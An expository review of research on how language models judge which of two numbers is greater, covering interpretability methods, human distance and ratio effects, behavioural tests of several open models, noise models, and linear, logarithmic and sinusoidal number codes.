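# How language models judge which of two numbers is greater

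## The comparison task and the methods used to study it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Any ability it has to compare numbers comes from that training. Models can usually pick the greater of two numbers, but in several settings they, like people, make more mistakes when the numbers are closer together.

Number comparison has become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks to find out how they compute. It is a good test case because the right answer is always clear and experimenters can choose the numbers freely. Most of the work uses small open models, from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters (learned numbers), to models with about 9 billion. Researchers have found parts of these models that carry out the comparison, but it is harder to establish whether those parts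 explain why models have trouble with close numbers.

### Two ways of posing the comparison

One form of the task hides the comparison in ordinary prose. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and left the model to supply the last two digits. Anything above 32 is right. They varied the start year and drew the noun from 120 words for things that last (a dynasty, a pilgrimage), then scored the model by its probability difference:

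Σ p(y) over years y > YY, minus Σ p(y) over years y ≤ YY

Here YY is the two-digit start year and p(y) is the probability of each possible ending. The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. Researchers still use the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three newer open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, each ranked a valid year first 99.6% of the time.

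This prompt contains only one complete number, the start year. The gap is measured from that year to each candidate ending, so every prompt covers the whole range of gaps. GPT-2's probabilities also reflect knowledge of the world. They drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training text seldom last longer. A low probability for 1790 is therefore not evidence of how well the model tells 90 from 32. Hanna and colleagues also measured the cutoff at the start year, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), which averaged 0.06. The average is small because the model spreads its probability over many valid years.

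The other form of the task is a direct question. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used the wording "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and checked whether the model scored " Yes" or " No" higher. They wanted a true-or-false computation, and worried that the year sentence encourages induction-like behaviour (roughly, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text). The six models they tested had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and answered between 98.1% and 99.8% of 1,000 random questions correctly.

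A model that scores well on random comparisons may still have a good deal of difficulty with the task, because most random pairs are easy. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, only about two pairs in a thousand differ by less than ten. A model could get all of those wrong and still score 99.8%.

In a variant of the direct question, the model produces the larger number itself. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example and then an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is".

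### One prompt through a transformer

All these models share a network design called the transformer. Before a transformer processes a prompt such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Tokenisers differ a lot in how they split numbers.

| Model | 1923 | 1732 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1923 | 17 · 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 |
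| Gemma 2 | 1 · 9 · 2 · 3 | 1 · 7 · 3 · 2 |
| Llama 3 | 192 · 3 | 173 · 2 |

GPT-2's tokeniser gives frequent strings their own token, including years of the twentieth century but not 1732. Hanna and colleagues left out years with their own token because their task needs a year that splits after the century. The Gemma and Llama rows are partly inferred. Bhardia and colleagues place the leading digits of the two numbers six positions apart in Gemma 2 and four apart in Llama 3, which leaves room for four tokens per number in Gemma and two in Llama. The break after 192 is consistent with a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left.

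These splits change what the model has to compare. In Llama 3, the first tokens, 192 and 198, already determine which number is greater. In Qwen2.5, the first two digits are the same and the third differs, and no single token represents 1923. Tokenisation also affects which pairs researchers test. Hindupur and colleagues used only two-digit pairs with different leading digits, so that an intervention would show up in the first digit of the answer. This keeps about 90% of all two-digit pairs, but the pairs it excludes all differ by less than ten, and they make up 405 of the 765 pairs in that range.

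Each token next becomes a vector, 3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5-7B. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position, a running total to which every layer adds its output. The attention heads add first. A head at position i collects from the positions up to and including its own:

head output at i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV, over positions j ≤ i

where x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i, j) is the weight the head puts on that position, and W_OV is a learned matrix. Then comes the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on one position at a time:

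MLP output = g(x · W_in) · W_out

W_in and W_out are learned matrices, g is a nonlinear function, and each entry of g(x · W_in) is the activation of one neuron. Qwen's MLPs add a gate to this form. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The decision margin is log p(" Yes") − log p(" No"). This equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. For 1923 and 1987, the margin should be negative because the correct answer is " No".

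Only attention heads move information between positions, and they only move it forward. The vector for the final colon initially contains no information about either number. Heads may bring both numbers to that position, where the MLPs compare them, or the comparison may happen earlier, at the second number, and a head may carry only the result forward. Both designs could give identical answers to every question, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

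### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's hidden states. For this task, researchers run the network on many comparison questions, save the hidden-state vector at the last digit of the first number, and fit a linear regression that predicts the number from the vector. If the regression predicts a value near 1923 for a prompt outside the fitting data whose first number is 1923, the vector at that position contains information about the number's size.

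Activation patching needs two prompts. Bhardia and colleagues swapped the numbers, which gives a "clean" prompt, "Is 1987 > 1923?", and a "corrupt" one, "Is 1923 > 1987?". They ran the model on the corrupt prompt, overwrote one internal activation with its value from the clean run, and measured how far the answer moved:

effect = (z_patched − z_corrupt) / (z_clean − z_corrupt)

where z is the logit, or logit difference, under study. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. With these particular numbers and one-digit tokens, patching at the very first digit must give 0: the two prompts are identical up to that point, and a position cannot draw on what comes after it.

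A patch can also show what kind of information an activation carries. Hindupur and colleagues give the example of a clean prompt with 60 and 10 and a corrupt prompt with 3 and 10. After the patch, the model answers 3. The patched activations therefore carry the position of the larger number, "the first one", rather than its value, which would have made the model answer 60.

Overwriting a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Path patching restricts the change to one route, so that in the 1923 question a single later neuron receives the head's output from the swapped prompt while all other components receive the original. Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a different corruption, replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01. When the start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, and the drop in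 the score shows how much that route mattered.

The logit lens multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix W_U to convert it into scores over the vocabulary. Applied to an attention head at the end of the 1923 question, it shows whether that head raises the score of " No" relative to " Yes". This works because the final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so each output contributes separately to the logits. The method misses any component that affects the logits only through later components.

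A circuit is a small set of components and connections that suffices for the task. To test a proposed circuit, the experimenter passes activations from the real prompt only through the circuit's connections, uses activations from a corrupt prompt everywhere else, and checks whether the model still favours " No". The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

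Probing and patching provide different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. A probe is a separate model, and it can pick up information that the network never uses. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that language models' answers mostly failed to reflect information that probes could recover from them. The probes ranked pairs of numerals in different notations with over 90% accuracy, while the language models were only 50 to 70% accurate when asked directly, with 50% being chance.

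Hanna and colleagues erased all the information about the start year that a linear probe could read from attention head outputs. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, so most of the ability survived without that information. The stronger procedure is to read the hidden states first and then intervene on what was found. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti et al., 2025) used regression to find directions that encode numerical attributes, then changed the comparison answers of three models by altering their hidden states along those directions.

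Patching can also miss how the gap between two numbers affects the model's judgment. Swapping the numbers isolates whatever separates "yes" from "no", but the gap is the same in both prompts. The formula also divides by the distance between the clean and corrupt answers. If the decision margin shrinks for close numbers, the divisor shrinks too, and a component that works badly on close pairs can get the same score as one that works equally well on all pairs. Measuring the gap's effect therefore requires sorting the pairs by gap and examining the raw margins.

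### The human effects behind the vocabulary

The terms for describing these errors come from psychology. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how an educated adult tells which of two digits is larger. People might judge digits as they judge lengths or weights, look up a stored answer for each pair, or count the space between the two values. The participants were female students at Stanford, according to Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2022) in *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*. They pressed a button on the side of the larger digit, and they took longer and made slightly more errors when the difference was small, which a plain lookup of stored answers would not predict.

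The distance effect is that people compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the difference between them is larger. *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison* gives the example that people pick the larger of 9 and 5 faster than the larger of 6 and 5. The size effect is that, for a fixed difference, small numbers are easier to compare than large ones. *Cognitive control in number processing* gives the example that 17 and 19 are easier to compare than 517 and 519. The ratio effect is that comparison gets easier as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller grows.

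People often confuse the direction of these effects. Shultz and colleagues divide the smaller number by the larger, so in their paper a high ratio means a hard pair. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) states the distance effect backwards in one sentence, saying that comparisons take longer as the numbers move apart, but its example (1 against 9 is faster than 1 against 2) is right.

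Are these three effects or one? Moyer and Landauer fitted their reaction times with a formula from research on physical quantities:

time = K · log( L / (L − S) )

The time people take to compare two numbers can be modelled as K × log(L / (L − S)), where L is the larger number, S the smaller, and K a constant. *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2018) reports that the fit correlated with the measured times at r = 0.75. Since L / (L − S) equals 1 / (1 − S/L), the formula depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, it gives 0.12 for 1 against 9, 0.69 for 1 against 2, and 2.20 for 8 against 9. This single ratio effect accounts for both the distance effect and the size effect. On the standard account, it arises because people represent numbers as noisy quantities, with noise that grows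 in proportion to the number.

Another account predicts nearly the same pattern. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026) describes a model in which the two effects have separate causes. Small numbers are easier because people meet them more often, and distant numbers are easier because one is more strongly associated with "large" and the other with "small". For example, if all pairs of digits from 1 to 9 turn up equally often, 9 is the larger every time, 8 is the larger 87.5% of the time, and 7 is the larger 75% of the time. Over these digits, the predictions of the two accounts correlate at −0.89, which is negative only because their scales run in opposite directions. A good fit to the ratio formula is therefore weak evidence by itself. When Krajcsi and colleagues tested the noisy-quantity model in more detail, it described comparisons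 of dot arrays fairly well but comparisons of written digits poorly, with systematic errors.

In *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026) had 33 people compare numbers from 11 to 99 with 55. Numbers above 55 are, on average, closer to it in ratio than numbers equally far below it, so people who judged purely by ratio would answer more slowly for numbers above 55. Participants did so with dots (815 milliseconds above, 743 below), but with written numbers they were slightly faster above 55 (556 milliseconds above, 568 below). People who showed a stronger distance effect with written numbers did not tend to show a stronger size effect. The two effects did correlate among participants who clearly showed both, and the dispute remains unresolved.

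A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, so a one-token answer provides no reaction time to measure. Hu and colleagues instead use the similarity between the model's internal vectors for two numbers, though error rates and decision margins are more direct measures.

The choice of numbers affects how well a test can distinguish a distance effect from a ratio effect. Over the 36 pairs of digits from 1 to 9, Shultz and colleagues found that the difference and the smaller-to-larger ratio correlate at −0.843, so a test on single digits can barely separate the two effects. Larger numbers make this easier. For example, 1923 and 1987 differ by 64, as do 23 and 87, but the larger number is 1.03 times the smaller in the first pair and 3.78 times in the second. If a model performs equally well on both pairs, its performance doesn't depend on the ratio.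 Even a clear distance effect wouldn't establish its cause, since a model that learns from human text could pick up the frequencies and associations of number words without having any noisy representation of quantity.

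## How the gap between two numbers affects the answer

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for a distance effect in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the early 2020s. With no reaction times to go by, they measured its confidence instead:

confidence = p(correct answer) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

When GPT-3 was asked directly to compare two numbers, its confidence in the right answer was too high for any effect of the gap to show. Less direct prompts avoided this problem by first giving two values, such as "x is three" and "y is seven", and then asking "Is x less than y?" The numbers were the words from "one" to "nine", which make 36 pairs, and each pair appeared in 120 versions that differed in order, punctuation and the choice of "less" or "greater". With these prompts, GPT-3's confidence generally rose as the difference between the numbers grew.

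The effect was statistically significant (F = 15.06, with 7 and 4,312 degrees of freedom), but the test counted all 4,320 prompts as separate observations. The prompts covered only 36 comparisons, each repeated with small changes of wording, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. The indirect prompt also requires the model to keep track of which value belongs to x and which to y, and this extra step could account for some of the lost confidence.

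The direct question may also have had a gap effect that the choice of measure hid. If p is the confidence, the decision margin is ln(p / (1 − p)). Two pairs with confidences of 0.990 and 0.999 look alike on a graph of confidence, but their margins are 4.6 and 6.9. Margins can keep growing when accuracy and confidence are already near their maximum, so they are the better measure for a task that models nearly always get right.

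Shaki and colleagues found the same pattern for words from "one hundred" to "nine hundred", and GPT-3's confidence was higher overall. These pairs have the same ratios as "one" to "nine" but differences a hundred times larger, so ratio alone can't explain the higher confidence, though the extra word "hundred" may have raised it in some other way. They found no distance effect for letters of the alphabet and a reversed effect for months, where GPT-3's confidence was higher for consecutive months than for distant ones.

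### Similarity as a stand-in for difficulty

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, examined models' internal vectors instead of asking the models to compare numbers. They fed the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, to six small models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART, each with roughly 110 to 140 million parameters). They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of numbers, assuming that two numbers with similar vectors are hard to tell apart.

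Similarity fell steadily as the difference between the numbers grew. A straight line fitted the averages with a mean R² of 0.950, where 1 is a perfect fit. The mean R² was 0.789 for the ratio effect and 0.654 for the size effect. The size effect was much clearer for digits (0.842) than for number words (0.596 in lower case, 0.519 with a capital).

These fits are less impressive than they look because Shah and colleagues averaged all the pairs with the same difference before fitting the line. This leaves only eight points and hides the scatter between pairs. The point for a difference of eight comes from a single pair, 1 and 9.

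The test for the size effect has a more serious problem. It groups the pairs by their smaller number, m, and averages the similarities within each group. But the differences run from 1 to 8 when m is 1, and the only possible difference is 1 when m is 8. The average difference in a group is (10 − m)/2, which falls linearly as m grows. A model whose similarities depended only on the difference, with no size effect, could therefore get an R² of 1 on this test.

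Even a sound measure of similarity would not be enough to determine how often these models answer wrongly, because a model can still separate two similar vectors well if a later layer is sensitive to the direction in which they differ.

### A ratio effect without human text

A distance effect in a language model could simply be an imitation of human writing. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) provides a good test because its model learned from no human text. The model is a transformer variant with about 300 million parameters that reads raw bytes. The researchers trained it on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences, each from a new, randomly built program.

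Each program is a small network of 8 to 32 nodes. Every node holds a value between −1 and 1 and updates it from the values of a few other nodes, using a randomly chosen equation and sometimes a little noise. At each step, the program turns the values of the first eight nodes into eight bits, which make one byte of the sequence. No program appears twice, so the model can't memorise them and can improve only by getting better at working out the rules of an unfamiliar sequence from its beginning.

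Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested number comparison by putting examples in the trained model's context, without changing its weights. Each line contained two three-digit numbers and a label, which was 1 when the second number was larger. The context held 8,192 such lines, followed by a new pair without a label. The model labelled 97% of new pairs correctly when one number was half the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15. Guessing would give 50%. With 500 questions at each ratio, the 68% is accurate to within about four percentage points.

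Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare this to the distance effect that Moyer and Landauer found in people, but they sorted the pairs by ratio, so it is more precisely a ratio effect. They found a similar decline, from 93% to 62%, when the model judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third.

So the effect doesn't require imitation of human writing or a noisy sense of quantity. Reading digits can easily make accuracy fall as the ratio between the numbers gets closer to 1. For example, a program could compare only the numbers' first digits and guess when they match. If one three-digit number is half the other, their first digits always differ and the program is always right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ in only about 35% of pairs, if the pairs are spread evenly over the range. The program's accuracy would be 0.35 + 0.65/2, or about 68%, which is what the model scored,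 though the match may be a coincidence.

### A forced-choice test with controlled ratios

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the most detailed behavioural test so far. Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes is proportional to their size, so how easily they can be told apart depends on their ratio. Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all in instruction-tuned versions, which have extra training to follow requests.

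In the main task, Cacioli asked models "Which represents a larger quantity", followed by two options labelled A and B, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The models would make too few errors to measure with plain digits, so Cacioli used phrases that the models have to interpret first. The 1,500 pairs combined five base sizes with six ratios between 1.05 and 3, with 50 pairs for each combination. Using the same ratios at several sizes makes it possible to separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the difference between the numbers.

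| Model | Accuracy | Better predictor of accuracy | Weber fraction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | ratio | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | difference | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | ratio | 0.18 (0.04 to 1.53) |

Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the range that Cacioli gives for people, 0.10 to 0.25, but their intervals are far too wide to show human-like precision. Llama's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's reaches 1.53, and at that upper limit Qwen could reliably tell two numbers apart only when one was about two and a half times the other. Mistral's Weber fraction is hard to interpret because a single Weber fraction describes a model only if its accuracy depends on the ratio.

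Cacioli compared how well ratio and difference each predicted the answers. Ratio fit better for Llama and Qwen, by 7.51 and 10.47 units of deviance (a measure of misfit), while difference fit better for Mistral, by 12.07. The p-values for Llama and Qwen (0.006 and 0.001) correspond to a test that assumes one statistical model extends the other. Mistral's result shows that this assumption doesn't hold, because an extension can't fit worse than the model it extends, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

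Mistral's tendency to follow difference rather than ratio also didn't carry over to another task. When Cacioli placed the two quantities in a short context, Mistral's accuracy rose to 86.3% and showed a ratio effect. Llama's accuracy was 90.6% and showed one too. On a third task, which asked for a rough comparison of expressions like "47% of 89" and "38% of 112", neither model showed a meaningful ratio effect. Whether a model follows ratio or difference seems to depend on both the question and the model.

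Cacioli's results for plain digits contradict each other. As a control, Cacioli asked the models to compare numerals such as 47 and 83. Llama and Qwen scored 99.9%, but Mistral scored 50.0% because it picked an option by its position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral lacks a working link between its representation of size and its answers. But a later experiment in the same paper, which altered the models' internal activations, also used comparisons of numerals, and Cacioli reports scores of 97.6% for Llama and 99.4% for Mistral.

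The two descriptions of Mistral can't both be right in general. It also seems unlikely that a model could choose correctly between "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" about three times in four but be unable to compare 47 with 83. The 50% probably comes from the wording or scoring of the control, and it is weak evidence that the model can't compare numbers.

### What noisy sizes would predict

The noisy-quantity account of human comparison gives an exact prediction for a language model too. Suppose the model encodes each number as the logarithm of its size plus an error. For two numbers a and b, with a the larger, the encoded sizes are:

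x_a = ln a + e_a

x_b = ln b + e_b

The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model answers correctly when x_a is greater than x_b, which happens when e_b − e_a is less than ln a − ln b. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2σ. So:

accuracy = Φ( ln(a/b) / (√2σ) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Accuracy is 50% for a ratio of 1 and approaches 100% as the ratio grows. It depends only on the ratio, so 20 against 10 is exactly as hard as 200 against 100. If the threshold is 75% accuracy, a common choice when there are two options, the Weber fraction follows directly from the noise, since Φ(0.674) is 0.75:

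Weber fraction = exp(0.674 × √2σ) − 1

The noise can be estimated from Llama's accuracy of 89.2% at a ratio of 3. Φ(1.237) is 0.892 and ln 3 is 1.099, so √2σ must be 1.099/1.237, or 0.888. At a ratio of 1.05, ln 1.05 is 0.049, and the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(0.055), or about 52%. Llama actually scored 75.2%, about 23 points higher. With 250 pairs at each ratio, sampling error could account for only about five of those points.

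The mismatch means that Llama does too well on close pairs, or too badly on distant ones, for its errors to come from this kind of noise alone. One remedy is to assume that some errors have nothing to do with the gap. Perhaps the model misreads an expression or settles on an option for some irrelevant reason. If it guesses on a share g of the pairs, then:

accuracy = g/2 + (1 − g) × Φ( ln(a/b) / (√2σ) )

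If the noise causes no errors at a ratio of 3, all the errors there are wrong guesses, so g/2 is 10.8% and g is 21.6%. To match the 75.2% accuracy at a ratio of 1.05, √2σ then has to be 0.053, about a seventeenth of the first estimate, and the Weber fraction falls from 0.82 to 0.05. The two estimates describe the same answers and differ only in what they assume about why the model gets easy pairs wrong.

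The table below shows several versions of the noise model. The last version assumes that Llama compares about half the pairs exactly and the rest using noisy estimates of each number's size.

| Version | Ratio 1.05 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, fitted at ratio 3 | 52% | 68% | 89% | 0.82 |
| Noise only, fitted at ratio 1.05 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
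| Noise only, with Cacioli's Weber fraction | 57% | 93% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Noise, plus guesses on 21.6% of pairs | 75% | 89% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Noise on 51% of pairs, the rest exact | 75% | 80% | 89% | 0.03 |

Cacioli's own estimate of 0.20 includes a correction for position bias. If it refers to the 75% threshold, it doesn't match the results at either end of the range. Llama's uncorrected accuracy is already above 75% when the numbers differ by 5%.

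The overall score helps to choose between the other versions. Llama got 78.5% of all 1,500 pairs right. Without the 250 pairs at the smallest ratio and the 250 at the largest, it averaged about 76.7% across the four ratios in between. Accuracy therefore barely rises at first. Cacioli reports that it rose at every step, so it can't have been higher than 81% at the second-largest ratio, and at least eight of the 14 points came in the final step to a ratio of 3.

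This is strong evidence against the version with guesses, which predicts 86% at a ratio of only 1.1. The version with exact answers comes closer, though its prediction probably still rises too soon. The exact-answer version also fits Llama's 99.9% on plain numerals, because in that version the model almost never picks the wrong number once it has turned both expressions into definite numbers. If that is right, most of the errors in the main task come from interpreting the phrases and are weak evidence of how the model compares two numbers once it has them.

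The synthetic-sequence model shows a smaller mismatch of the same kind. If noise is fitted to the model's 97% accuracy at a ratio of 2, it predicts 57% accuracy when the numbers differ by a fifteenth, but the model scored 68%. Guessing at random on 6% of the pairs would be enough to explain the difference, and accounting for those guesses would lower the estimated Weber fraction from 0.28 to 0.11.

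Applying the formula to language models raises another difficulty. In people, the noise varies from one trial to the next, so a person may get the same pair right today and wrong tomorrow. Cacioli always took the model's most likely answer, which is the same each time for the same prompt. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that the model gets the same quarter of the pairs wrong every time, so the "noise" has to be a fixed error in how the model encodes particular numbers or phrases.

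This makes the theory easier to test. If a model encodes 45 as slightly too large, it should tend to make mistakes when comparing 45 with 46 or 47, and do unusually well when comparing it with 43 or 44. Errors that didn't follow this pattern would suggest a different cause. Qwen's results also show that a ratio effect can occur without visible uncertainty. Its answers were much more confident than Llama's, with an average entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options) of 0.077 against 0.288, but its accuracy depended on ratio at least as clearly.

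### When a larger distance makes the answer worse

Models also handle orderings of things other than numbers. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to find out when distance between two items in an ordering helps and when it hurts. They measured distance as the number of places between the items, from 1 to 6.

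In the first test, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Each question asked whether a statement like "Brazil > Spain" was true, based on one of five familiar orderings, such as countries by population or animals by weight. In 82 of the 110 combinations of model and ordering, the model was more accurate at a distance of 6 than at 1.

The second test used a new ordering of people by height. The prompt listed ten facts in scrambled order, each comparing two people next to each other in the ordering ("Bob > Mike", "Tom > Dan"), and then asked about two of the people. The effect tended to reverse, and 15 of the 22 models were less accurate at a distance of 6 than at a distance of 1.

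Russin and colleagues explain this with two strategies. A model that has learned an ordering can store a rank for each item and compare the ranks. If the ranks are noisy, distant items are easier to tell apart, for the same reason as in the formula above. A model that meets an ordering for the first time has to connect the facts one by one, such as inferring that Bob is taller than Tom because Bob is taller than Mike and Mike is taller than Tom. Longer chains leave more room for error. If each link succeeded 90% of the time and the model guessed whenever a link failed, accuracy would fall from 95% for one link to 77% for six.

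Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Russin and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning before answering. Of the 19 models for which the effect could be estimated, 18 needed more text for larger distances in the new orderings. In the second, the researchers altered the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that encodes rank made the model worse at familiar orderings but didn't harm its step-by-step reasoning about new ones. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they read the listed facts, had roughly the opposite effect.

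The same pattern appears in small transformers that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch. After learning an ordering of seven items only from questions about neighbours, these networks were more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones. The items had no sizes and had never appeared in human text. A distance effect can therefore arise just from learning an order, so finding one in a language model is not evidence of anything specific to numbers.

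Russin and colleagues chose the items in the familiar orderings so that Qwen3-32B would be near chance at a distance of 1 and near perfect at a distance of 6, which makes it likely that accuracy will also increase with distance in similar models. For most of the orderings, they also spaced the items by a constant ratio. For example, neighbouring countries on the list differ in population by a factor of about 1.6, and countries six places apart by a factor of about 18. In terms of population, the result is therefore a ratio effect, and some of the difficulty must come from remembering the populations.

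Seven of the 22 models didn't show the reversal. Russin and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, one by Rane and colleagues and one by Wu and Deng, that found the ordinary distance effect for orderings given in the prompt.

The order of numbers is about as familiar as any order, so this account predicts that close numbers are harder to compare than distant ones, which is mostly what tests with numbers have found. The reverse effect, with close numbers easier to compare, would suggest that a model was moving from one number to the next, as in counting. GPT-3's results for months may come from a similar process, or they may only show that consecutive months often appear together in text.

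### Position bias, frequency and number size

A preference for one answer can look like a problem with close numbers. Suppose a model's margin in favour of option A is:

margin = k × ln(A/B) + c

The first term reflects the numbers, and the second is a fixed preference for option A. If c is positive, the model is always right when the larger number is in position A, but when it is in position B, the model is right only if k × ln(B/A) is greater than c. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy is 50% for close pairs and 100% for distant ones, even without noise. The margin shrinks for close numbers in this example, but the bias causes all the errors.

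In Cacioli's first version of the task, accuracy was 50% because of position bias. That version asked the same questions as the second, but without the A and B labels or each model's usual chat format. Researchers can measure the bias by asking every pair in both orders. Russin and colleagues did this by presenting each pair once as a true statement and once as a false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score exactly 50%.

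The frequency of numbers in text is harder to separate from their size. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a large sample of web pages and found that frequency falls with size according to a power law:

frequency of n ∝ n^(−0.773)

By this formula, 10 appears about six times as often as 100. For any two numbers a and b, the difference in log frequency is −0.773 × ln(a/b), so it depends only on their ratio. A model that had no representation of size and picked the rarer number, with some noise, would therefore produce a perfect ratio effect. Krajcsi and Kojouharova's account of the human size effect uses a similar idea.

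Frequency could also affect accuracy less directly, if models were trained on more examples with small numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tested whether larger numbers make arithmetic word problems harder for eight language models. For one of them, phi-2, the estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 depending on the prompt, where a value below 1 means that larger numbers lowered the odds of a correct answer. Word problems involve much more than comparison, but the result is a reason for caution with tests that increase the numbers while keeping the difference between them fixed. In such tests, the ratio of the larger number to the smaller moves closer to 1, and the numbers also become rarer and longer, so any of these changes could cause the extra errors.

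Round numbers can help separate the effect of frequency from that of size, because they are more common than the power law predicts. If a model relies on frequency, it should often judge 100 to be smaller than 97, but make fewer mistakes on 97 and 103. If it relies on size, the two pairs should be about equally hard.

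## How the size of a number is encoded inside the model

The noise formula assumes that a model encodes each number as the logarithm of its size, plus an error. Researchers have reported linear, logarithmic and sinusoidal codes for size in the hidden states of open models. The type of code matters for close numbers, because each type places different pairs of numbers near each other.

### Three codes for size

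In a linear or a logarithmic code, the vector for a number n is a fixed vector h₀ plus a multiple of a single direction, v:

linear: h(n) = h₀ + n · v

logarithmic: h(n) = h₀ + ln(n) · v

If v has length 1, the distance between the vectors for a and b is |a − b| in the linear code and |ln(a/b)| in the logarithmic code.

A sinusoidal code places each number on several circles, much as a clock shows one time with several hands. On a circle with period T, the position of n is:

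( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

A number's position on a circle with period T repeats every T numbers, so with period 10 it depends only on the last digit. Two numbers a and b are 2 · |sin(π(a − b)/T)| apart on each circle, and the overall distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances. The table uses three circles, with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

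| Pair | Linear | Logarithmic | Sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 20 and 100 | 80 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| 20 and 110 | 90 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| 10 and 110 | 100 | 2.40 | 0.62 |

In the linear code, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110, but in the logarithmic code, 10 and 20 are about seven times as far apart as 100 and 110. If every vector had the same amount of noise, a linear code would produce a distance effect without a ratio effect, while a logarithmic code would produce a ratio effect.

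Distances in the sinusoidal code depend only on the difference between the numbers, but they don't grow steadily with it. For example, 10 is about as far from 110 as from 20. The code's advantage is that it keeps neighbouring numbers distinct. Although 47 and 48 are only 0.006 apart on the circle with period 1,000, they are 0.62 apart on the circle with period 10. The model would still have to combine several circles to work out which number is greater, because positions on each circle repeat after one period.

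### What probes recover

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted a linear regression to the hidden states at each layer to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and adding a nonlinear layer did not improve them. But fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the actual number.

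The word "linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the probe rather than the spacing of the numbers. They used the probe to predict each number's logarithm because the numbers covered a wide range, and a logarithmic code would let a linear probe make that prediction well.

A probe can also achieve a high correlation on these numbers from their length alone. Zhu and colleagues used equally many questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, digit count alone would explain about 99% of the variance in their logarithms. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe's predictions fell into bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, so the middle layers clearly encode more than length.

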